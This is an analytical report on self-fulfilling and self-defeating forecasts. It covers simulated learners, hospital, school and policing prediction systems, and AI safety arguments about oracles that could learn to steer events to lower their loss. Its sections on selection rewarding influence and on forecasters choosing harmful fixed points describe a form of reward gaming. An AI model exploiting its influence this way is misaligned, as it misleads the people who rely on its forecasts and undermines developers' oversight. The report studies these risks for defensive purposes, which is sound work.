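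Suppose people now read the oracle's forecasts, and its model of the world correctly includes their reaction. If the newspaper were to print 0.55 for the bank, the model would give a 0.538 chance of a run, so the forecast would not match. Changing the forecast to 0.538 changes the model's estimate again. If the oracle keeps revising its forecast until the two agree, it will go through the same sequence as the monthly refits and reach 0.1 before the newspaper has printed anything.

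Treutlein and Hudson treat the two players in the game described earlier as parts of the oracle, one choosing the forecast and the other updating the beliefs. They do not show that any trained model works like this, and the argument depends on what the model has learned. Historical training cannot settle that question, because different rules give identical answers when nobody reads the forecast. For the bank with u = 0.4 and an influence of 0.5, each of the following rules would print 0.4 in training. They disagree once depositors react:

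| Rule the model has learned | Forecast | True probability of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk as if nobody will read the forecast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Match the forecast to the risk it will produce | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Choose the forecast with the lowest expected loss | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Treutlein and Hudson's argument depends on the middle rule. It also requires the model to have something like a belief separate from the forecast it reports, and to understand its own influence without having seen an example of it in training. A model might do this by analogy with opinion polls or credit ratings that moved events in the past, or it might treat its own forecasts as if nobody read them. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a model can do well in training while pursuing a different objective, which shows only on new kinds of questions.

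They also connect the argument to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its choice will cause. If it believed that the depositors' response was correlated with its forecast but not caused by it, the only choices it could stand by would be fixed points. That belief would be false for a newspaper whose readers queue at the bank after reading it. A causal reasoner with accurate beliefs would count the response among the effects of its choice, which leads to the bottom row of the table.

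Later retraining on resolved outcomes would favour the middle rule. For the three forecasts in the table, the average supervised gradients are −0.4, 0 and +0.2, so updates would raise the forecast of 0.4, leave 0.8 unchanged and lower the forecast of 1. But the model need not learn the rule itself. It could reach 0.8 by adjusting how it weighs the bank's condition, as in the case of misplaced credit, without representing its own influence.

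A search inside the model could also reach a forecast that retraining would not. Retraining pushes forecasts away from the bank's fixed point at 0.6, but a model that solves f(p) = p by another method can reach it. For example, if it starts from 0.2 and 0.8 and keeps halving the interval that contains a solution, it ends at 0.6. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the search for a fixed point may itself steer events, with possibly bad consequences. Developers could not detect this from accuracy on past questions, so they would have to test a model on questions where its answer changes the outcome.

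## What simulations and controlled experiments found

Forecasters are hard to test on real questions where the forecast changes the outcome, because nobody sees what a different forecast would have caused. Researchers have therefore built artificial test cases. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an early set of tests on very small learners. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never exploited their influence, but groups of learners that kept copying their best-scoring members often did.

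### Two numbers to predict

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step with no information to base them on, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first usually has a variance of σ², but it is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5.

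Raising the prediction for the second number from 0 to just above 0.5 adds its square, about 0.25, to the expected error on that number, and removes σ² from the error on the first number at the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that stays just above 0.5 has an expected error of 1.25 per step, while one that stays at 0 has an expected error of 2. A learner fails the test if it predicts above 0.5 for the second number.

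The paper's introduction says the prediction for the first number controls the variance of the second, but in the detailed description and plotted results, which this report follows, the prediction for the second number controls the variance of the first. The learning rate is also inconsistent. It is 0.001 in the description of the test, but the results section lists random starting values between 0.01 and 1.0 for all experiments.

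The mix-up over the numbers is harmless, but the learning rate affects how to interpret the results. If the learner sees one outcome per step, its prediction fluctuates randomly around zero with a standard deviation of √(η/(1 − η)), where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.001 this is about 0.03, so a prediction that starts near zero would practically never reach 0.5. At η = 0.1 it is 0.33, and the prediction is above 0.5 about 7% of the time. Copying can only spread behaviour that some learner already shows, so the higher range of learning rates fits the results better.

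Plain gradient descent passed almost every time. This is consistent with the missing influence term but doesn't show that it is the reason. The average supervised gradient for a is 2a, which pulls the prediction back to zero. The effect on the other number is a sudden jump at 0.5, so a small change in a doesn't change that number anywhere else. A gradient that counted the effect would therefore also be 2a, and training with it would pass the test.

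In a smoother version, the two gradients would lead to different predictions. Suppose the variance of the first number were 1 − a for a prediction a between 0 and 1. The long-run expected error would be 1 + a² + (1 − a), with a slope of 2a − 1, so gradient descent on that error would settle at 0.5, while supervised updates would still settle at 0.

### Copying the best-scoring learners

Krueger and colleagues also trained the same learners with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every T ordinary steps, the procedure scored each learner by its loss at the last step and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It then randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. This procedure is an outer loop, meaning that it selects whole learners by their measured performance and leaves their ordinary updates unchanged.

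Learners trained this way often predicted above 0.5, though the paper plots these results without stating a failure rate. The outer loop does not calculate an influence term, but a learner whose last prediction was above 0.5 now has an easier number to predict, so it tends to score well and the procedure copies it. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an exceptional learner, and with shorter intervals, which give more opportunities to copy it.

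The same could happen with the newspaper's AI if its developers ran many versions at identical banks and kept whichever had the lowest Brier loss on live forecasts. Selection would favour the false forecast of 1 over the self-confirming 0.9, because its expected loss is 0.036 lower. But this difference is small compared with the random variation in scores. Each of two versions would need scores from about 84 bank-months to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.036. If the developers compared them over only a few months at one bank, chance would mostly determine which version they kept.

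Developers now use this kind of selection on language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight models in parallel and let weak ones copy strong ones. The population outperformed eight independent runs with the same amount of compute on all four benchmarks, which covered reasoning and tool use. The researchers scored the models on fixed validation tasks, so no model could raise its score by changing the answers. If developers of a forecaster replaced those tasks with live questions that its published forecasts could affect, the same procedure would reward influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that forecasters could come to exploit their influence if developers train them with methods other than gradient-based updates.

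### A game against one's own last move

The companion test uses reinforcement learning on a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers its reward at the next step by 1. The researchers gave future rewards zero weight, so they wanted the agents to defect. Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method defected, but many trained with population-based training cooperated. In the appendix, which reports populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation required both a sufficiently large population and short intervals.

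Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step, so the outer loop never used more than one reward at a time. The appendix explains this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, and the procedure replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the new defector also earns 0.5, because the last move in its own game was to cooperate, but the original defector earns −0.5. If one keeps applying the rules, both defectors soon earn −0.5, and copies of the cooperators replace them. Agents mostly repeat their previous moves, so even a one-step score reflects what an agent did earlier.

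Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed two explanations: the outer loop rewards results over a longer period, and it picks up the correlation between an agent's past and present moves. They tested each explanation separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy gradient on the total reward over T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1, which supports the first explanation.

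For the second, they used Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With no weight on future reward, each estimate is the average immediate reward that followed the action. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But in a long run of defections, nearly every defection follows another and earns −0.5, while in a long run of cooperation, cooperating earns 0. The two averages can therefore stay nearly equal.

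In 3 of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Only 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, failed this way. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers began the run by planting a memory of one defection that had earned −0.5 and setting the previous move to cooperation.

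This result doesn't apply directly to supervised retraining. Q-learning averages the rewards that followed its own actions, so the effects of an earlier action can affect the average for a later one. A supervised update moves the forecast towards the label, regardless of how earlier forecasts scored. The result is still evidence against relying on a simpler safeguard, giving future rewards no weight, to stop delayed effects from influencing training.

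### A news site that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. They used supervised learning to train a neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict which type of article each visitor would click. The site used these predictions to choose its top article. In the simulation, visitors came back more often if the top article interested them, and seeing a type of article increased their interest in it. The predictions could therefore become more accurate either because the network improved or because the audience became easier to predict.

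The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 networks each, run with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

A recommender might change its audience more just because it is more accurate, so the researchers also compared networks at the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in both the mix of users and their interests above 60% accuracy, but with smaller changes at low accuracy. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong networks can benefit from changing the audience. The overall pattern held only if the site started with a roughly even mix of users and users' loyalty changed faster than their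 interests.

The audience also changed under plain supervised training, even without an influence term, because the effects of predictions were part of the environment. The outer loop increased this drift.

### Moving learners between environments

To address this, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner benefits, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the one responsible. In both small tests, this reduced exploitation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented every Q-learning failure.

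Context swapping failed on the simulated news site. It did not significantly change the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the audiences become less alike over time, so a network adapted to one audience may be wrong for the next.

Moving the learner would also do little in the newspaper example. In the small tests, the benefit of influence arrived one step late, so the researchers had time to move the learner before it received that benefit. A forecast of a bank run changes the same outcome on which the developers score it, so moving the AI to another city every month would not stop its influence from affecting its score. The move would help only with effects that carry over, such as a warning in January that leaves the bank weaker in February.

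### Simulated lenders and recommenders

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining without an outer loop on a simulated lender. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict defaults from ten features. After each deployment, to lower their predicted risk, the simulated applicants adjusted three of those features: their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real-estate loans. Each feature moved by ε times the model's weight on it, where a larger ε means that changes are easier to make. The lender then retrained on the adjusted records.

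Full refits stopped changing the model after a few rounds when ε was small, but never settled when it was large. Single gradient steps followed the same pattern more slowly. Of the values tested, the theorem guaranteed convergence for full refits only at ε = 0.01 and for gradient steps at none, so the gradient steps that did settle were cases the theorem didn't cover. In a version with two features, retraining with a small ε ended close to the model with the lowest expected loss.

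The simulation supports the results on when retraining converges, but its forecasts had no influence on the labels. Applicants changed their features, while the researchers kept their repayment records fixed, so a prediction of default never caused or prevented one. The researchers also did not train a second lending model with the effect of deployment included in the gradient.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender whose decisions do change the label. A positive decision raises the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and a negative one lowers it by 20%. The model starts out unbiased about what users want, but after about 10,000 steps of retraining, its predictions settle roughly 0.2 above users' underlying interest in one group and 0.2 below it in another. As in the earlier balance-sheet example, the model's estimate of users' interest includes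 part of its own effect.

### Experiments with neural networks and language models

More recent work uses larger models but usually still simulates the predictions' influence. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) trained an image classifier on different mixtures of ordinary and mirror-image photographs. They then simulated two groups of users, one for each kind of photograph, and let the group with the more accurate predictions grow. An equal mixture gave 93.5% accuracy, while either group alone gave 92.6%. With retraining, the simulated population still moved away from the more accurate equal mixture and towards one group, because the larger group got better predictions and grew further.

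They also prove that accuracy can rise without any training. Suppose a fixed model is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another, and the groups are initially equal in size. As users in the second group leave, overall accuracy rises from 85% towards 90%. Rising accuracy in deployment is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything, including how to exploit its influence. Here the predictions changed who used the system but not the correct label for any photograph.

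The experiments in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) include a language-model system whose router determines which responses are sampled and then learns from the results. The paper examines how precisely developers can know where such retraining will settle. It finds that ordinary confidence regions, which reflect only the latest round's sampling error, can miss the stable model far more often than they should.

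The bank example shows roughly why. At the fixed point of 0.9, where the response has a slope of 0.64, each refit passes on 64% of the previous month's error and adds a new one. The long-run standard deviation is therefore 1/√(1 − 0.64²) ≈ 1.3 times the one estimated from a single month's data, and an interval labeled 95% would contain 0.9 only about 87% of the time.

Other papers that train language models to forecast study accuracy rather than influence. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model generates several lines of reasoning about each question and learns from a ranking of how close each came to the actual outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses different proper scoring rules as rewards. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) tests ways to keep forecasts of series such as traffic and disease accurate when the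 forecasts shift the data, a subject the paper calls understudied.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate the missing term in a neural or language-model forecaster. Such an experiment would retrain the same model on outcomes that its forecasts had changed, once with the influence term and once without it, and keep everything else the same. The bank example would be a suitable test, since a starting forecast of 0.55 should fall to 0.1 without the term and rise to 1 with it. A third group of models, selected by their live scores, would show how much of the term's effect an outer selection loop restores.

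### What a built environment can establish

In a simulation, researchers write the response function, so they know what every alternative forecast would have caused. They can then show that a given algorithm can exploit its influence, or that it doesn't in a case where doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues made their small tests extremely simple so that a learner's failure to exploit its influence would not just reflect a lack of ability.

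The researchers chose the sudden jump at 0.5, the planted memory and the rates at which readers' interests change, so the size of the effects means almost nothing outside the simulations. In *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025), each simulated person tries 100 random changes to their features and picks the one with the lowest score from the classifier. Real people may respond less consistently, or to something other than the score. None of these experiments estimates how often a deployed forecaster would exploit its influence.

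The random forecasts described earlier could measure a real response function, and Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose them as a test to run before training a model. For yes-or-no predictions, they compare how often the event happens after each prediction. If the two rates are α₀ and α₁, the number of cases needed for each prediction, at the usual 5% significance level, is

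N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

The formula gives about 9 cases each for two forecasts for the bank, 0.3 and 0.7, because the chance of a run is 0.246 after the first and 0.718 after the second. For forecasts of 0.70 and 0.71, it gives about 12,400 each. Even these numbers are low, because the expected difference only just reaches significance at these sample sizes, and a test would miss a real effect about half the time. Large effects can therefore be detected with few cases, but measuring the slope of f at a particular forecast would take many thousands.

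Measuring the response would still not show what the model had learned. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, point out that a low error may mean that the model understood the process or that the system pushed the process towards the prediction. They list separating these explanations as an open problem and suggest that developers start by storing each forecast with the model version, the action people took and the outcome.

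## What deployed prediction systems show

Real systems give weaker evidence about self-confirmation than simulations do, because nobody knows the response function in a hospital, a school or a police department, and people who act on a forecast rarely record what they did in response. Of the cases below, only the school system's influence has been estimated from real records, and the estimate is weak evidence that its forecasts are self-defeating.

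| Forecast | Action it prompts | Outcome recorded | Retrained? | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with end-stage cancer | Doctors withhold radiotherapy | Survival at six months | No | Hypothetical example and proof |
| Survival in intensive care | Doctors withhold life support | Survival | Yes | Hypothetical example |
| On-time graduation | Schools help high-risk students | Graduation | Every year | Comparison of students near a cutoff |
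| Location of crime | Police send patrols | Crime that police record | Yes | Mathematical model and simulation |
| World events, by language models | Often none | How the question resolved | Yes | No measurement |

### Accurate forecasts and withheld treatment

Doctors sometimes reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for the patients most likely to do well. For example, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how an accurate model used this way can harm patients and still look successful.

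Their example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then stops treating patients with low predicted survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours and die sooner, but such tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

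Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have one kind of tumour and half have the other, and that the centre treats only patients with a forecast above 0.5.

| Tumour | Forecast | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For every 1,000 patients, 100 more now die within six months, yet the AUC, the usual measure of a medical model's performance, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the deaths are now more concentrated among patients with low forecasts. The average Brier loss also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22.

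Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is a looser condition than f(p) = p, which the forecast of 0.4 doesn't meet because only 20% of those patients now survive. They prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and doctors give it only to the group with the better forecast. The proof assumes two groups of patients and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike. It doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on old records, so a model can do well in a validation study and still be self-fulfilling.

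A rising AUC can be a good sign. If the centre had previously treated nobody and now treated only patients with good forecasts, a higher AUC would mean that some of those patients were living longer. To interpret the change, the centre has to know whom it treated before.

### Calibration before and after deployment

Checking calibration would expose the problem in this example, because patients with a forecast of 0.4 now survive only 20% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this check. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records, so that its forecast for each group equals that group's survival rate under the old policy. It stays calibrated only if the new policy leaves each group's survival rate unchanged. The change in a group's survival rate is

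(change in treatment) × (effect of treatment).

For patients with fast-growing tumours, treatment goes from 1 to 0 and its effect is 0.4 − 0.2, so the outcome changes by (0 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = −0.2. This product is zero only if the group's treatment stays the same or has no effect. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed nothing that matters to patients, and the paper concludes that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment.

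The theorem covers a single fixed model. If the centre retrains on the new patients, the supervised update lowers the forecast for fast-growing tumours from 0.4 to 0.2. The model is then calibrated again, but the patients still go without the treatment that would have doubled their chance of survival. The forecast of 0.2 is a fixed point, and retraining has removed the miscalibration, which was the only sign of the problem in the records.

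### Retraining on patients who went untreated

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of retraining in a hypothetical model that predicts survival for patients with severe lung failure. Doctors use the predictions to decide who may go on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. From records for 2015–20, the model gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient who has also had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%, so this patient is denied it and dies. Other transplant patients are also denied ECMO, and after retraining on records for 2020–25, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

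ECMO may also improve in the meantime without anyone noticing. Suppose 30% of transplant patients would now survive on it. A forecast of 0.3 would then also be self-confirming, because the hospital would treat those patients and 30% would live. Retraining cannot arrive at that forecast, since no recent record describes a transplant patient on the improved machine.

Medical forecasts can also prevent the outcomes they predict. In another of their examples, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors prevent it with fluids and hydrocortisone. The model then appears to overestimate the risk. If developers retrained it without recording the treatment, it would predict a fairly low risk for such patients, and doctors who trusted the new forecast might not treat them in time.

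Hospitals still have good reasons to retrain. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compares a fixed model with retrained ones over a simulated period from 2018 to 2023. The fixed model had an average AUC of 0.875. Its performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC to 0.893. No doctor acts on forecasts made in a simulation like this, so it measures the benefit of retraining without the feedback that real use could add.

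*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help only if there were enough such patients (the ECMO example has none) and if doctors had not chosen them for being healthier in ways the records miss.

Another remedy is to forecast the outcome under each possible treatment. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, the model would give 0.4 with radiotherapy and 0.2 without it. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) proves that correct forecasts of this kind exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the treatment. Both numbers then stay correct whatever the doctor decides. But each patient's outcome tests only one of them, so a hospital that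 never treats a group of patients cannot check the forecasts for that group under treatment.

These forecasts also remain open to manipulation if training rewards influence. In one of Boeken and colleagues' examples, an event has a probability of 0.5 without an intervention and 0.25 with one. Reporting both probabilities correctly leads to no intervention and an expected Brier loss of 0.25, while reporting 0.4 for both leads to the intervention and a lower expected loss of 0.21. A supervised update on the resulting outcomes would move the forecast for the intervention case from 0.4 towards 0.25, because the update does not reward prompting the intervention.

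Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by running a trial that randomly chooses which clinicians can see its forecasts. Comparing the two groups' patients would measure the effect of the forecasts, including the effect of doctors withholding treatment because of them. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

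### Dropout forecasts in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studies nearly a decade of its data. The department labelled about 11% of students high-risk and recommended that schools attend to them first, but did not say what help to give. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

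The department trained new models every year on the five most recent groups of students whose graduation outcomes it knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14 onwards, so schools could have seen scores for three of those five groups. The department was therefore retraining on outcomes that its own forecasts might have changed. The models, which included random forests and boosted decision trees, were fitted to past outcomes as fixed labels, so nothing in the training rewarded a score for its effect on a student.

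A useful dropout warning should make its own prediction wrong, because the student gets help and graduates. Perdomo and colleagues looked for this effect using the department's cutoffs. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to a student's predicted chance of graduating and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 0.785. Students just below and just above that cutoff had nearly the same predicted chance and similar backgrounds, but different labels. A jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would therefore measure the effect of the label. The estimates cover only districts whose staff logged in to see the scores at least once a year.

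| Change of label | Distance from the cutoff | Estimated change in graduation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | Within 0.005 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high risk | Within 0.01 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk | Within 0.02 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate risk | Within 0.01 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

All the estimates are in the direction of self-defeating forecasts, but every interval includes zero. The main estimate, 4.8 points, is based on 1,888 students. An effect of that size would matter a lot to a school, since it is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

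Even so, it would be far too small to overturn the forecasts. Fewer than 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, compared with nearly 97% of low-risk students. The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, as they would if help had worked, but help is unlikely to explain most of the error. Among White students with an 80% graduation rate, for example, the predicted chance was only around 35%. To explain that 45-point gap, help would have had to work far better for those students than it did near the cutoff.

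In a second test, Perdomo and colleagues checked whether the scores and labels helped predict graduation beyond the student features used to produce them. Adding them to a new model made almost no difference, with a squared loss of 0.052 either way. But the researchers warn that yearly retraining may not have varied similar students' scores enough for such a test, so the result is weak evidence that the scores had no effect.

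Labels might also discourage students or lower what teachers expect of them. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former Milwaukee student, Kennise Perry, who said of children listed as high-risk that "you're not even giving them a chance". The comparison at the cutoff measures only the net effect of help and discouragement, so a small estimate could be the sum of two larger effects in opposite directions.

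Later accounts of the study differ in how firmly they state its result. In the 2025 conference version, Perdomo and colleagues still say that the system may have raised graduation by a single-digit percentage and that they cannot reliably rule out no benefit. In November 2026, Farina and Perdomo cite the same study as showing empirically that the chance of graduation jumps at the cutoff. They also write this as an inequality in which students below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students above it. Across the state, however, students below the cutoff graduated less often. The inequality makes sense only for students very close to the cutoff, and even for them the data make a jump probable but do not establish it.

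If the effect is real, retraining could undo it. Suppose a high-risk label raises some students' chance of graduating from 0.75 to 0.80. A model retrained on students like them would learn to predict 0.80, which is above the cutoff for the label, so the next students would not get the label and their chance would be 0.75 again. As with the central bank's loans, no score would be self-confirming. But the predictions would swing slowly, because the department had to wait about five years to learn whether an eighth-grader had graduated.

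### Patrols and recorded crime

A forecast can change the record of crime without changing crime itself, as with the police captains described earlier. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses software that sends officers to areas where it predicts crime, then updates on the crime they find. The paper models this process as a version of Pólya's urn in which the police draw a ball to choose the day's patrol area and add another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime.

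Suppose a patrol has an 11% chance of finding a crime in area A and a 10% chance in area B, and that these rates never change. If the forecast p is the share of patrols sent to A, the share of recorded crime that comes from A is

f(p) = 0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p)).

A city that starts with equal patrols records 52.4% of its crime in area A, which is the correct share. If it then divides its patrols in that proportion, the next share is 54.8%. Each refit multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.1, so A receives 72% of the patrols after 10 refits and 91% after 24. The only fixed points are shares of 0 and 1, and retraining moves A's share away from 0 and towards 1. A slight difference in crime therefore eventually sends nearly every patrol to one area, and the other area produces almost no records.

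This happens because patrols can record crime only where they go. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to crimes discovered in areas that officers visit more often. If each crime's weight is inversely proportional to the area's share of patrols, p cancels out of the formula and the forecast stays at 52.4%.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols in the same way, and Ensign and colleagues find that including these reports in the data weakens the feedback but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, suppose 52.4% of the crimes residents report are always in A. If these reports make up half the data, the forecast settles at about 55%. If they make up a tenth, it settles at 70%.

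This model holds crime rates fixed, so predictions affect only what police record. Real patrols may also deter crime, and the two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose an area has 100 offences a month and police record 20% of them. Extra patrols reduce the offences to 90 but raise the recorded share to 40%. Recorded crime then rises from 20 to 36 while actual crime falls by a tenth. The prediction that prompted the patrols therefore led to less crime, but it still appears correct when scored against the label, which is recorded crime.

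The analysis shows that a plausible way of collecting data produces such a loop without any reward for influence. It doesn't measure how far patrols in a particular city have drifted, which would require a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the police go.

### Language models trained on resolved questions

Most of the language-model forecasters described earlier trained on questions that had already closed, so their own forecasts could not have affected the labels. *FutureWorld* is the exception because it predicts open events each day, but this daily cycle works just as well if nobody outside the project reads the predictions. The papers on these systems measure accuracy and don't compare outcomes when people see a forecast with outcomes when they don't, so they provide no evidence that the models' forecasts helped bring about the outcomes they predicted.

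The outcomes of closed questions can still reflect the influence of other forecasters. Suppose the newspaper had been printing an older model's forecast of 0.9, and 90% of the banks suffered runs. A new model trained on those records would learn to predict 0.9 for such banks, even though it had no part in causing the runs. If the newspaper then switched to the new model, depositors would see the same number and react in the same way. The new model would have the same fixed point as the old one, even though it had never published a forecast before the switch. Outcomes of prediction market questions could be influenced in a similar way, because the market's odds are public while the event is open and people may act on them.

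### What a confirmed forecast leaves open

Even a complete set of outcomes may not show whether a forecast mattered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, it changes only how the patient dies. The record would be the same for a patient whom treatment would have saved, since in both cases the model predicted death and the patient died. Doctors therefore cannot learn from the record which forecasts were mistaken.

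The same difficulty applies to whole models. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the data at a stable point do not refute the model that produced them. Nor do they reveal how the model came to be there. Take the ECMO example after the machine has improved, when transplant patients have a 30% chance of survival with treatment and none without it. A model that predicts 0% could have reached that forecast in at least two ways:

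- **Supervised retraining.** The model started at 9%, the hospital withheld treatment, and retraining lowered the forecast to match the deaths.
- **Selection by live scores.** The developers tried several models and kept the one with the lowest Brier loss on its own patients. A forecast of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.21, while a forecast of 0 has no loss at all, because every untreated patient dies.

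The forecasts, treatments and deaths would look the same under supervised retraining and selection. The two processes would differ if the hospital started from a forecast of 0.3. Supervised retraining would on average leave that forecast unchanged, but selection would replace it as soon as a model that predicted 0 entered the comparison. An investigator would therefore need the earlier versions of the model and the rule the developers used to choose between them to tell the two processes apart.

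Wisconsin is unusual because its education department gave Perdomo and colleagues its models as well as its data. They could therefore describe how the department fitted each year's model and which students' data it used. The graduation records alone would not have shown that the training treated every outcome as fixed.

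## Safety arguments that rely on the missing term

Several safety arguments depend on training that treats outcomes as fixed. They share the idea that if training never rewards a model for changing events, it gives the model no incentive to learn how to change them.

### Whether retraining encourages self-fulfilling forecasts

Some people on online AI safety forums argue that developers encourage self-fulfilling prophecies when they read a forecast, act on it and then compute gradients from whether it came true. Others reply that gradient descent only corrects each forecast locally, so it need not favor such prophecies, though trying many models and keeping the one that scores best would favor them.

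Each side is right about one meaning of "encourages". Retraining tends to produce self-fulfilling forecasts. It raises a forecast for the bank from 0.65 to 0.9, which is accurate only because depositors read it. But supervised updates don't reward the forecast for its effect on depositors. If they did, they would push it past 0.9 to 1, which is inaccurate.

One forum participant argued that a model able to foresee its own effects would settle on whichever fixed point gave the lowest loss. A critic responded with a procedure that simulates a million outcomes, moves the forecast 1% of the way towards the right answer for those outcomes, and repeats. In the critic's example, the forecast ended at the fixed point with the higher loss.

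The participant then withdrew the argument and offered a simpler case against it. Suppose a model gives outcome A a 70% chance and outcome B a 30% chance, and its forecast makes those chances true. The labels match the forecast on average, so training has no systematic error to correct, even if B would be easier to predict. Random variation in the outcomes can still move the forecast, as in the urn example.

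### The case for stop-gradient forecasters

Treutlein and Hudson think the safest oracle would answer only questions about things it cannot influence. Among oracles that have influence, they prefer those with a stop-gradient, because these report what they believe, which gives people better information for their decisions, and do not pick a fixed point to suit a goal.

Earlier results support both reasons. Oesterheld and colleagues found that score-maximising forecasters usually misreport. Retraining never compares the bank's two attracting fixed points.

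But the fixed point may still be harmful. Treutlein and Hudson expect their oracle to be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen one is likely to be safe. The bank example meets neither condition, since a starting forecast drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a 40% chance of ending at 0.9. A single fixed point can also be harmful. In the earlier example where the chance of an event is 0.1 + 0.8p, retraining settles at 0.5. If the event were harmful, it would happen half the time, although a forecast of 0 would cut its chance to 0.1.

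### Four other routes to influence-seeking

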